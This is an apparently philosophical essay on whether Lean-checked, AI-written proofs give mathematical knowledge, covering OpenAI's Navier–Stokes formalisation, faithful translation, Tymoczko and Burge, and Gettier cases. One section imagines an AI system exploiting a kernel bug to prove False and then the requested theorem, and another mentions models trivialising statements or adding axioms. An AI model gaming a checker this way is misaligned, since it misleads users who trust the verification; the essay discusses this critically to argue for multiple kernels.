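DeDeo and Duede raise this question as a problem for the Standard View, which holds that a written proof is correct when it warrants the existence of a corresponding formal proof. Philosophers who hold this view often don't explain what "corresponding" means. Suppose mathematicians already trust a long, clumsy proof of a theorem, and someone proposes a short, elegant one. If any formal proof of the theorem counts as corresponding, then producing one shows only that the theorem is provable, which they already knew. To learn whether the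 elegant idea works, they need a formal proof that follows it.

Judging whether a formal proof confirms a written one can take some interpretation. DeDeo and Duede offer this faulty argument that there is no largest prime. Assume that N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime. But M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede object that M need not be prime. For N = 5, it is 121, or 11 × 11. A more generous reader could reply that the argument already assumes no prime exceeds N. Under that assumption the step is valid, because if M were composite it would have a prime factor no larger than N, and no such number divides M. On this reading, someone could formalise every line. Whether a Lean proof would confirm the written proof or repair it depends on what the writer meant by "so" in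 "so M is prime".

For longer proofs, people have to rely on indirect evidence, and DeDeo and Duede describe three kinds. Someone can compare the structure of the two proofs, know that the formal one came from working through the written one, or find that one clears up something obscure in the other. Any of these can mislead, but they tend to fail for different reasons, so together they give stronger evidence.

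Human formalisers produce much of this evidence as a by-product, because writing Lean by hand is so laborious that they need a plan that follows the original argument. One team formalised the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, now a theorem, about sets with few distinct sums. The paper has about a hundred theorems, numbered formulas and definitions, while the Lean project has at least 910 separately stated items. A reader can compare many of these items with the paper without following the code in between. An AI system can work without such a plan. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, wrote a valid Lean proof that there is no largest prime, but the steps resemble no obvious human argument.

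### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Another of the million-dollar prize problems is whether smooth three-dimensional solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth. In 2026 OpenAI proved that they can break down in finite time. It published a paper of more than 120 pages and a Lean project that it says formalises "the results presented in" the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they found places where the code proves something different from what the paper states.

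One of these is an estimate for an equation on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined, so that functions on it repeat in both directions. Given a smooth function F with average zero, the task is to find the function N⁻¹F whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r takes. For every m, the two versions are:

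- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here the constants Cₘ and Kₘ do not depend on F. The paper needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the solution, and the Lean code needs five more.

The difference comes from a small choice in how each proof shows that a sum is finite. Both versions write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. Solving the equation means dividing the size of each wave by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|, which can multiply the size by about |k|. Taking m derivatives can multiply it by a further |k|ᵐ or so. If F has r bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|ʳ, which offsets this growth. With r = m + 4, the resulting terms shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. Their sum is finite, since in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof relies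 on an auxiliary lemma that uses the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs r = m + 5.

The paper's argument here is standard and looks right. The extra derivative doesn't affect the theorem either, because F is infinitely differentiable and the weaker estimate is enough for the Lean proof. But the Lean code does not prove the paper's version of the estimate. A mathematician who applied that version to a function with only m + 4 derivatives, believing that Lean had checked it, would be relying on the paper alone.

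The other mismatch is larger. Late in the paper, a lemma shows that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. Its proof bounds an integral that involves the difference between the two pressures. The paper's bound uses only one measure of the velocity difference w, while the Lean bound also involves the gradient of w, and the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses an easier case of that theorem, which brings in the gradient. A formal proof cannot simply cite a result that nobody has formalised, which may be why the AI system used the easier case.

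A proof of the lemma shows that w is zero, so the integral is zero and the paper's bound is trivially true. But this doesn't support the paper's derivation of the bound, which has to work without assuming that w is zero. A machine-checked proof can therefore confirm a theorem, and even an intermediate claim in the paper, without confirming the paper's reasoning for either.

Bastounis and colleagues are right that the formalisation does not guarantee that the written proof is correct, but they go too far in suggesting that such a check may offer no confidence at all. An AI system can easily find a new proof of a fact about a cubic polynomial, but it is much less likely to find an unrelated proof of the Navier–Stokes result. In the torus estimate, the written and formal proofs use the same method and differ by one derivative. The Lean project is therefore fair evidence that the paper's overall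 plan works. It is weaker evidence about any particular lemma, so a referee would still have to read the lemmas.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could guarantee faithful translation, a task they call "harder than any computational problem". Their argument concerns texts that assume something exists. For example, a textbook might pick a polynomial p with integer coefficients and define n₀ as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and note that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

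The identity is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A natural Lean version still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets r = 1 and proves the identity for that number.

A faithful translator would have to notice the problem and refuse. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no program can do this correctly for every polynomial, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops). They can make the task as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n₀.

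The proof assumes that a trustworthy translator always answers correctly, either by giving a faithful translation or by saying that none exists. Nobody expects this of a human expert. A referee who came across the textbook's definition would ask the author to prove that n₀ exists rather than try to settle an arbitrary equation. An AI system could do the same, or say that it does not know. The theorem does not rule out a system that is right whenever it answers, and Bastounis and colleagues expect that a trustworthy system would often have to admit that it does not know.

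The theorem shows that no program can decide whether the textbook's assumption is true, which is a question about polynomials more than about the meaning of the text. A translator could write "if such an n exists, then …" without knowing whether one does. The theorem therefore has little bearing on whether an expert can compare a lemma in a paper with a lemma in Lean. GPT-6 Astra could also make such comparisons. When told which passage to examine, it reported each Navier–Stokes mismatch in just over three minutes.

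Experience gives better grounds for caution than the theorem does. In the spring of 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. They counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised. Jack McCarthy went through that book and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Experts caught these mistakes quickly, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that mistakes will be harder to catch in projects with millions of lines.

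### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an internal model. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. It also warned in the project's notes that some results without Lean code "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a catalogue of part of the release).

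Counts of the Lean coverage differ. On Xena, Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, have some Lean code, but he also speaks of 290 theorems with Lean code. These figures can both be right if some theorems appear in more than one paper, which is likely because there are almost twice as many papers as problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. That would be about 303 of the papers, which is close to Buzzard's numbers, but only 156 of the problems. Coverage may also have grown between the two counts, since *On mass-produced math* was written four days after the release and Buzzard was writing five weeks after it, and OpenAI had promised to add files. On Buzzard's figures, more than half of the papers had no Lean code.

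Even where there is code, the formalisation may be incomplete. Buzzard reports that the Lean code for around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The paper proves the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected the same of the document on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture that links topology with algebra. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished when the company released them. The code for the other 252 or so theorems does state the main result. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original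 problems, and in November Buzzard still knew of no systematic check.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. It is reasonable to count this as a success for Lean in checking theorems, since no one could have formalised a step with the wrong sign, but it is poor evidence about the accuracy of written proofs. If a paper with Lean code contains a sign error in its written proof, the theorem may still be true, as the theorem about the cubic polynomial was despite a wrong factorisation, and then nobody has to withdraw the paper. Withdrawals among such papers should therefore be rare even if their written proofs are no more accurate than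 those in the other papers.

### Explanations attached to checked theorems

An AI-written explanation of a checked theorem has the same weakness as these papers, because Lean has not checked the explanation itself. This is true whether the explanation guided the formal proof or was written afterwards, as the guides to the Riemann proof were. Mathematicians often discover a bad argument because it leads to a false result, but a checked theorem is true however bad its explanation is. A fluent explanation with a broken step may therefore go unchallenged for longer beside a checked theorem than it would alone.

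If an AI system writes the explanation directly from the Lean code, someone still has to check that the explanation matches the code. Bastounis and colleagues consider using this approach to test an existing paper, and note that someone would have to check the new text against both the code and the paper. A reader who only wants to understand the formal proof can skip the comparison with the paper.

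If every claim in the explanation were attached to the Lean lemma that is supposed to prove it, readers could compare pairs of short statements, which is much easier than following the code between them. In the Navier–Stokes paper, they would see m + 4 in one statement and m + 5 in the other. The proof must also use the lemma. In OpenAI's project, Bastounis and colleagues found another version of the pressure bound that Lean checks but that the main theorem does not appear to need. An explanation built around that bound could consist entirely of machine-checked statements and still be wrong about why the theorem holds.

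## Do we know a theorem whose proof nobody has understood?

A checked theorem may come with a bad explanation or none. Most people who came to believe the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 had heard that several programs had accepted a proof, but could not say why the hypothesis is true. If knowledge is justified true belief, then whether they know the hypothesis depends on whether they believe it and whether that belief is justified, since the hypothesis is true.

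Whether someone believes the theorem is an easier question than whether that belief is justified. Believing the theorem takes some grasp of its statement, but none of its proof. Someone who has never met the zeta function can be sure that the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is true" is correct, but has no belief about where the function's zeros lie. A number theorist who understands the statement can believe the theorem in the full sense after reading only the announcement by the Lean and Mathlib communities.

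### What could justify the belief?

Most philosophers of mathematics have held that a person's own grasp of a proof justifies their belief in a theorem. In *Proofs for a Price*, De Toffoli (2024) describes the received view that, apart from axioms, only a genuine proof gives someone good first-hand reasons to believe a mathematical claim. Nobody had such reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis when the communities certified it, because nobody had read the 17 million lines of the proof. A number theorist who trusts the announcement relies on testimony.

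Another approach, *reliabilism*, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. People who ran several kernels on the Riemann proof formed their belief by a process that very rarely accepts a false theorem, and they did not have to take anyone's word for the result.

In practice, people combine these sources. Someone who ran the kernels but did not read Mathlib's definition of the zeta function depends on a reliable process for the proof and on testimony for the statement. They would lose their support for the proof if they discovered a bug in the kernels, and for the statement if they learned that Mathlib had been reviewed carelessly.

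### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers began to argue about beliefs of this kind after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with a computer's help in 1976. The theorem says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that countries sharing a stretch of border differ in colour. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England.

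They argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, one of them has the fewest countries. This smallest counterexample cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. Shrinking such a country until it disappears would leave a map with fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. The three neighbours would use at most three of those colours, so the missing country could be put back in the fourth, and the original map would not need five.

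Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if, like this one, it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Appel and Haken found a list of reducible arrangements and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them, so there is no counterexample. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes a version of the list with 1,936 entries, and later versions have fewer. Most entries need a much longer argument than the country with three neighbours, so Appel and Haken used a computer to check the cases.

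In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what kind of knowledge mathematics gives. Knowledge is *a priori* if its justification does not depend on experience, and *empirical* if it does. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote Tymoczko's main complaint: "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". The argument runs roughly as follows:

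1. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, which means that a person can take it in and verify it as a whole.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because the computer's part is too long.
3. Mathematicians therefore believe the theorem partly because they believe that the computer worked as intended.
4. Whether a computer worked as intended is an empirical matter.
5. So their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

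Step 4 is hard to deny. Early Pentium processors divided certain numbers wrongly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when a program for generating primes gave inconsistent results, and reasoning alone would not have revealed it.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that Tymoczko's argument proves more than he wanted. Many traditional proofs also contain calculations, and a reader who accepts them relies on the empirical assumption that someone calculated correctly. If relying on that assumption makes knowledge empirical, much of mathematics was empirical long before 1976.

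Later work reduced how much people had to take on trust, but did not make the proof surveyable. A 2009 blog post, *the four color theorem*, reports that Appel and Haken's proof had a number of wrong details that needed fixing. In the 1990s Robin Thomas and colleagues published a new proof that avoids some of the original's trickier arguments but still needs a long computation. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) in 2005. People who accept the theorem can now trust Coq's kernel, which has checked a great deal of other mathematics, instead of programs written for this one theorem. They still rely on a computer, so Tymoczko's argument applies to Gonthier's proof too, and to the Riemann proof.

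### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge answered Tymoczko in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He accepts that nobody can survey the proof and that the computer might have failed, but denies that the theorem's justification includes a claim about the computer.

The reply starts from memory. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof remembers having proved a lemma on page 3 and uses it. Whether the memory is accurate is an empirical matter, since it depends on the mathematician's brain. Yet "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of the proof, and nobody would call its conclusion an experimental result. Burge concludes that people may rely on memory in reasoning without first gathering evidence that it works, as long as they have no reason to distrust it. The reasoning they remember is what supports their conclusion.

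Burge extends this to Appel and Haken's computer. They programmed it to carry out checks that they understood and could in principle have done by hand, so the computer was carrying out their reasoning. Their belief in the theorem rests on that reasoning, as it would if they had done the work themselves and remembered it. Evidence of a malfunction would undermine the belief, but they did not need evidence that the computer had worked correctly.

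Each side depends on a disputed premise. Tymoczko must assume that if a method works only when some empirical fact holds, that fact is part of the justification. This is too strong, because it would make every proof longer than a few lines empirical. Burge must assume that people may trust a program as they trust their own memory. But people can test a program from outside, whereas they can't check their memory without using it, and Appel and Haken would have been careless not to test theirs. Burge's defenders can say that the tests only establish that the program does the intended reasoning, and that this reasoning then supports the theorem. But if the tests had to come first, it is hard to see why they are not part of the grounds for accepting the theorem.

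Burge later withdrew part of this view. In the 1990s Burge had also held that people can gain a priori knowledge from what others tell them. By 2011, as Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge had decided that this was a mistake. A person must perceive someone's words correctly to learn from them, so perception is part of what justifies the belief. Burge called such knowledge "barely empirical". By contrast, a mathematician who misreads a diagram but then sees for themselves why a theorem holds is still justified in believing it, because the justification comes from their own understanding.

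A person who reads Lean's verdict on a 17-million-line proof is more like the listener than the mathematician with the diagram, because if they misread the verdict, they have no understanding of the proof to fall back on. On Burge's later view, then, their knowledge also seems to be barely empirical, which is close to Tymoczko's conclusion. Their knowledge can still be secure. People's knowledge that Paris is in France is entirely empirical, and it is more secure than many beliefs that rest on long written proofs.

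Burge's account also distinguishes the kernel from the AI system that found the proof. A kernel applies rules that people understand, one step at a time, so it can count as doing their reasoning for them. Nobody can describe a large language model in this way. But people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because kernels accepted its proof do not have to trust the model, just as someone who checks a proof does not need to know how its author found it.

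### True results with flawed proofs

In a Gettier case, a justified belief is true only by luck. Such cases are named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described some in the 1960s. De Toffoli retells an older example from Bertrand Russell. Your clock stopped yesterday at four in the afternoon. You wake at four in the morning, look at the clock and conclude that it is four. Your belief is justified, because you had no reason to distrust the clock, but it is true only because you happened to look at the right time.

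Many philosophers thought that Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck, could not occur in mathematics. If only a genuine proof can justify a mathematical belief, then every justified mathematical belief is true, and not by luck. Barton (2021), in *Mathematical Gettier Cases and Their Implications*, notes a further obstacle. Philosophers usually construct a Gettier case by starting with a justified false belief and changing the circumstances so that it happens to be true, but no change of circumstances can make a false mathematical statement true.

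Barton avoids this problem by looking at how mathematicians justify their beliefs. They rely on what De Toffoli calls *simil-proofs*, which are arguments that qualified people accept as proofs but that may contain an unnoticed error. Someone who believes a theorem because of a faulty argument can be right by luck, even though the theorem itself cannot be true by luck.

Barton's main example is Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002. In 1992–93 he wrote a paper that became a foundation for later work on motivic cohomology, a theory that links algebra with topology. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used its results. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker,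 more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and Voevodsky published the corrected argument in 2006.

The main results had been true all along. Barton argues that between 1993 and 1999, Voevodsky and the people who used the paper had justified true beliefs that were not knowledge. Those who cited a result without studying its proof were not careless, but they depended on the same luck. De Toffoli mentions a different paper of Voevodsky's in which the result was false. Belief in that result was justified but not true, so it was an ordinary mistake rather than a Gettier case.

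It is less clear how large an error must be before it prevents knowledge. A misprint in a proof obviously does not. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, is at the other extreme. Kempe tried to free a colour for a country with five neighbours by swapping colours in two parts of the map, but one swap can spoil the other. Percy Heawood exposed the gap in 1890, and nobody proved the theorem until 1976. Kempe was right that four colours are enough but can hardly have known it. Voevodsky's case falls in between, since the repair needed a new lemma but no new theory. Barton accepts that these cases come in degrees, and suggests that most justification in research mathematics is imperfect in this way.

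### A Gettier case for a proof assistant

Barton briefly considers computers too, imagining a machine with two faults that happen to cancel out. A buggy kernel gives a more realistic case. Suppose that a kernel has a flaw that allows a proof of False, as Lean's did until July 2026. A user who has never seen Euclid's proof asks an AI system to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The system finds the flaw and uses it to prove a theorem named `bad`, whose statement is False. It then adds one line:

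```
theorem primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ p.Prime := bad.elim
```

The statement says that for every number n there is a larger prime. The proof, `bad.elim`, applies the rule that anything follows from False. The user reads the statement, finds that it says the right thing, runs the kernel and sees it accept the file. The user now has a true belief, and good grounds for it, because the kernel has an excellent record. But the same kernel would also have accepted this:

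```
theorem notPrimes : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ p.Prime := bad.elim
```

The user is right only because they asked for a proof of the true statement rather than its negation, so they do not know the theorem. Anyone who read the file would see the trick, but nobody reads a file of several million lines. Checking the file with a second kernel that lacks the flaw would also expose the trick.

The bug does not undermine every belief based on the kernel's checks. Kernels with the same bug had checked Mathlib, and it would be strange to say that nobody knew the library's theorems until someone fixed it. Ordinary Lean code could not reach the faulty part, so the kernel was reliable for the proofs people normally gave it.

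This exposes a known difficulty for reliabilism, since the same process can be reliable or unreliable depending on how narrowly one describes it. Before July 2026, "acceptance by Lean's kernel" was very reliable for ordinary proofs, but it could be wrong every time for files designed to exploit the bug. How strongly acceptance justifies believing a theorem therefore depends partly on where the proof came from. An AI system that keeps revising a file until the kernel accepts it may be more likely to find a flaw in the kernel than a person formalising an argument they already understand. This is a reason to check AI-generated proofs with several kernels.

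### How much would more checkers help?

Extra kernels do nothing about a wrong statement, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each of three checkers gives a wrong verdict once in 1,000 times, and that their errors are independent. All three then err together with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Suppose also that one formal statement in 100 fails to express the intended theorem. The chance that at least one of these things has gone wrong is

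1 − (1 − 0.000000001) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.010000001,

which is almost exactly one in 100. A fourth checker of the same quality would reduce the first risk to one in a trillion and make no noticeable difference to the total. It would help far more to have someone read the statement. If that reader catches half of all misstatements and finds nothing wrong with this one, the total risk falls to about one in 200.

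Real checkers are not fully independent. Yu and Jia point out that all such programs depend on compilers, operating systems and processors that nobody can audit completely. Suppose a shared fault makes all three checkers wrong together once in 100,000 times, which is again an invented number. The risk from the checkers is 10,000 times higher than before, but still only a thousandth of the risk from the statement.

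The actual risk of a wrong statement varies from theorem to theorem. It was far below one in 100 for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement experts had already reviewed. It could be higher than one in 100 for a theorem that depends on thousands of lines of AI-written definitions that nobody has read.

### Do language models follow the same rules as people?

Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs written by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that checking the proofs does not solve this.

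They adapt a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Any person has added only finitely many pairs of numbers. Kripke describes a function called *quus* that gives the same answers as addition for numbers up to the largest the person has used, and different answers beyond that. The person's past answers fit both functions, so we cannot tell from them which one the person was following.

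A language model also learns from a finite set of examples. Any number of correct answers would fit countless other rules as well as the intended one. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model that treats 2 + 2 as 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5. Tests that never reach that line would not reveal the difference.

Tanswell and Berg do not think the argument threatens all mathematical knowledge, even though people also learn from finitely many examples. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in this way and can easily correct it when they do. Language models lack this background and already make strange, unpredictable mistakes.

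In their view, trusting a model's proof is therefore like trusting the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which uses randomly chosen numbers to look for signs that a given number is not prime. A number that is not prime passes one round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion times. Passing 20 rounds may be more reliable evidence than a long written proof, but mathematicians do not count it as a proof. Tanswell and Berg infer that mathematical justification requires something other than a low risk of error.

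Their reply about shared biology weakens the claim that reliability is irrelevant. They distinguish people from models partly on the basis of experience, in which people have rarely diverged and models have behaved oddly. Much of their evidence about models comes from studies of GPT-4 in 2023. If later models diverge from people as rarely as people diverge from one another, only the differences in biology and culture remain.

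When a kernel checks the proof, the argument loses most of its remaining force. If a model writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, the kernel applies its own rules and rejects that line, regardless of how the model would have handled addition elsewhere.

Tanswell and Berg anticipate this answer. They point out that a model may also have translated the theorem into formal language, and may have made it trivial or added an axiom in the process. These dangers are real, but people can guard against them by checking Lean's list of axioms and agreeing on the statement in advance, without understanding the model. The worry is more serious when a model also writes the definitions. It could define some group in a slightly nonstandard way and use that definition consistently in the proof, and the kernel would accept both.

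Someone then has to read the definitions. Tanswell and Berg observe that people are bad at watching for rare errors in work that is usually right, and that this gets harder as the work improves. Mathematicians also know where human authors tend to go wrong, while a model's mistake could be anywhere in a fluent text. These are good reasons to test definitions by machine where possible.

Tanswell and Berg also say that even a correct verdict from a proof checker gives only probable support, as the computer's part in the four-colour proof does. This is Tymoczko's argument again. If it works, it applies to every formal proof checked by computer, including one that a person typed by hand, so it gives no special reason to distrust a checked proof because a language model wrote it.

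### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects to relying on Lean for a different reason. Friedman believes results that pass Lean, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). On this view, Friedman will not know that OpenAI's October results are true until studying them and being personally convinced.

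The standard comes from René Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing unless he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman thinks this is too strict for everyday life, but that mathematicians can meet it because their subject is abstract. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture a line that crosses it three times, and failing to do so convinces them. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical version of this sceptical attitude, but thinks a certificate is a poor substitute for going through the process oneself.

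By this standard, mathematicians know surprisingly little of the mathematics they use. Barton collects several mathematicians' remarks about relying on results they have not checked. Timothy Gowers considers it enough for a result to be accepted by experts one has good reason to trust. Emmanuel Kowalski wrote in 2009 that he had no doubt about a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite fields, which Deligne had proved twice. Kowalski had not mastered the second proof, though he had used it much more often than the first. Many results in number theory depend on Deligne's work, but few of the people who use it understand the whole proof.

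The grounds for such trust can be informal. The post *the four color theorem* tends to accept Appel and Haken's proof as correct, without first-hand knowledge of it. It mentions a friendship with Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and praises Haken for modestly giving earlier mathematicians most of the credit: "Someone like that deserves to be right." Haken's modesty has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, though the son's account is at least some evidence about the programs.

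Trust in Lean compares well with trust in authority, where people believe a claim because of who makes it. Anyone with a large enough computer can check a Lean proof, including a rival who hopes to find a mistake, and the author's reputation does not affect the result. People who only read about the check still depend on testimony, but only about whether a program ran and what it printed. Reporting that correctly is easier than judging whether an 800-page argument has gaps.

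One advantage of ordinary reliance on experts is that someone who cites Deligne's theorem can usually find a person who has worked through the proof and can explain it. In November 2026, anyone citing the Riemann proof could find people who had run the kernels, but nobody who had worked through the argument. According to Burge's account of testimony, as Graham presents it, a listener usually gains knowledge only if someone earlier in the chain had it. The people who ran the kernels meet this condition if a reliable check can give knowledge, and there is no good reason to deny that it can. But they cannot explain why the theorem is true, because they do not understand the proof.

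Friedman's claim is more convincing if "know" means something like what Socrates meant by it, which requires working out why a thing is true. In that sense, nobody comes to know a theorem from a certificate or from a journal's table of contents, so the complaint is not specific to Lean.

### Who knows the theorem, and what do they know?

Friedman asks what one person can know alone, but mathematicians also speak of what they know collectively. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is spread over thousands of pages by many authors, and Barton doubts that any single person knows all of it. But many people have each mastered a part, and together they can answer questions about the whole.

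Even this shared knowledge was incomplete for years. One part of the classification relied on an unpublished typescript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. In 1989 someone noticed that it left out certain small cases, and Michael Aschbacher circulated a proof of them in 1992. Tanswell and Berg report that mathematicians who work on the classification expect it still contains errors but believe experts could easily fix them. The community's confidence therefore rests partly on experts' ability to repair the proof, which they have only because they understand its parts.

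The steps of the Riemann proof are far less likely to contain an error than those of the classification, because several kernels checked all of them. But when the proof was certified, nobody had mastered its separate parts, so combining what everyone understood would not have produced the proof. The mathematical community and many of its members knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they did not know why, either individually or together.

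People can be in this position with much simpler claims. A standard Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have only one solution. Mathematicians know this because a computer searched all possible 16-clue puzzles and found none with a single solution. The search justifies their belief, but it does not show why the minimum is 17 rather than 16 or 18. An explanation may also come long after the proof. More than 20 years after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, Thomas still described it as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, despite having helped to find a new proof.

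## What does understanding a proof add to knowing the theorem?

Mathematicians often look for a new proof of a theorem that nobody doubts. As Avigad points out, this would be hard to explain if proofs served only to establish that theorems are true. People who already know the theorem must get something else from the new proof.

### One theorem, two proofs

Avigad illustrates this with a fact about whole numbers from Diophantus's *Arithmetica*. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, in two ways: 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². In general, if x and y are each a sum of two squares, then so is xy.

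One proof uses only school algebra. Write x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², and expand the brackets:

```
xy = (a² + b²)(c² + d²)
   = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²
   = (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)
   = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²
```

For 5 and 13, this gives 4² + 7². Every line is easy to check, but Avigad finds that the proof leaves the result mysterious. The third line subtracts 2abcd in one place and adds it back in another, and a reader may not know why.

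The other proof uses *Gaussian integers*, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The conjugate of α = a + bi is conj(α) = a − bi, and the norm of α is the product of the two:

N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − b²i² = a² + b²

The sums of two squares are therefore exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. Now −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and arithmetic treats them alike. If someone replaces i by −i throughout a correct calculation with sums and products, the calculation is still correct. It follows that conj(αβ) = conj(α) conj(β), and so

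N(αβ) = αβ · conj(α) conj(β) = α conj(α) · β conj(β) = N(α) N(β).

If x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is a sum of two squares.

This proof also explains why 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². But 3 − 2i also has norm 13, and multiplying 2 + i by it gives 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1².

Lean accepts either argument. The algebraic proof takes one tactic:

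```
theorem two_squares (a b c d : ℤ) :
    (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2) = (a*c - b*d)^2 + (a*d + b*c)^2 := by ring
```

The norm proof would help answer new questions, such as whether numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave in the same way, though it would not make the original theorem any more certain. It suggests replacing i with √−2. The norm of a + b√−2 is a² + 2b², and the rest of the argument goes through unchanged. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². Someone who had only the algebraic proof could reach the same result through the formula (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)², and `ring` would confirm it, but they would have to guess the formula first.

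### Reconstructing the plan

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking each step and finding it correct. He wrote that it does for some people, but that most also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. As long as the steps seem "engendered by caprice", these readers do not think they have understood. The 2abcd in the algebraic proof seems arbitrary to anyone who can see that the step is allowed but not why it is there.

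Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, develop Poincaré's remark into a definition. On their account, a person understands a proof if they can rationally reconstruct its plan. A plan is a tree of intentions, with the intention to prove the theorem at the top. Any intention that the author cannot carry out in one inference branches into smaller ones. Their example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every integer n:

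- Show that n² + 3n is even when n is even. If n = 2k, it equals 2(2k² + 3k).
- Show that n² + 3n is even when n is odd. If n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2).
- Conclude that it is always even, since every integer is even or odd.

To reconstruct the plan, a reader must find the tree and see why a sensible person would have chosen each branching. Here, a sensible person would treat even and odd numbers separately because that is a standard way to prove something about all integers. A reader who can reconstruct only part of the tree and its reasons partly understands the proof. Someone who only verifies the proof needs none of this, and takes the steps in a different order. They check the conclusion last, but it belongs to the first decision in the plan, much as a traveller books a flight before choosing a bus to the airport, even though the bus ride comes first.

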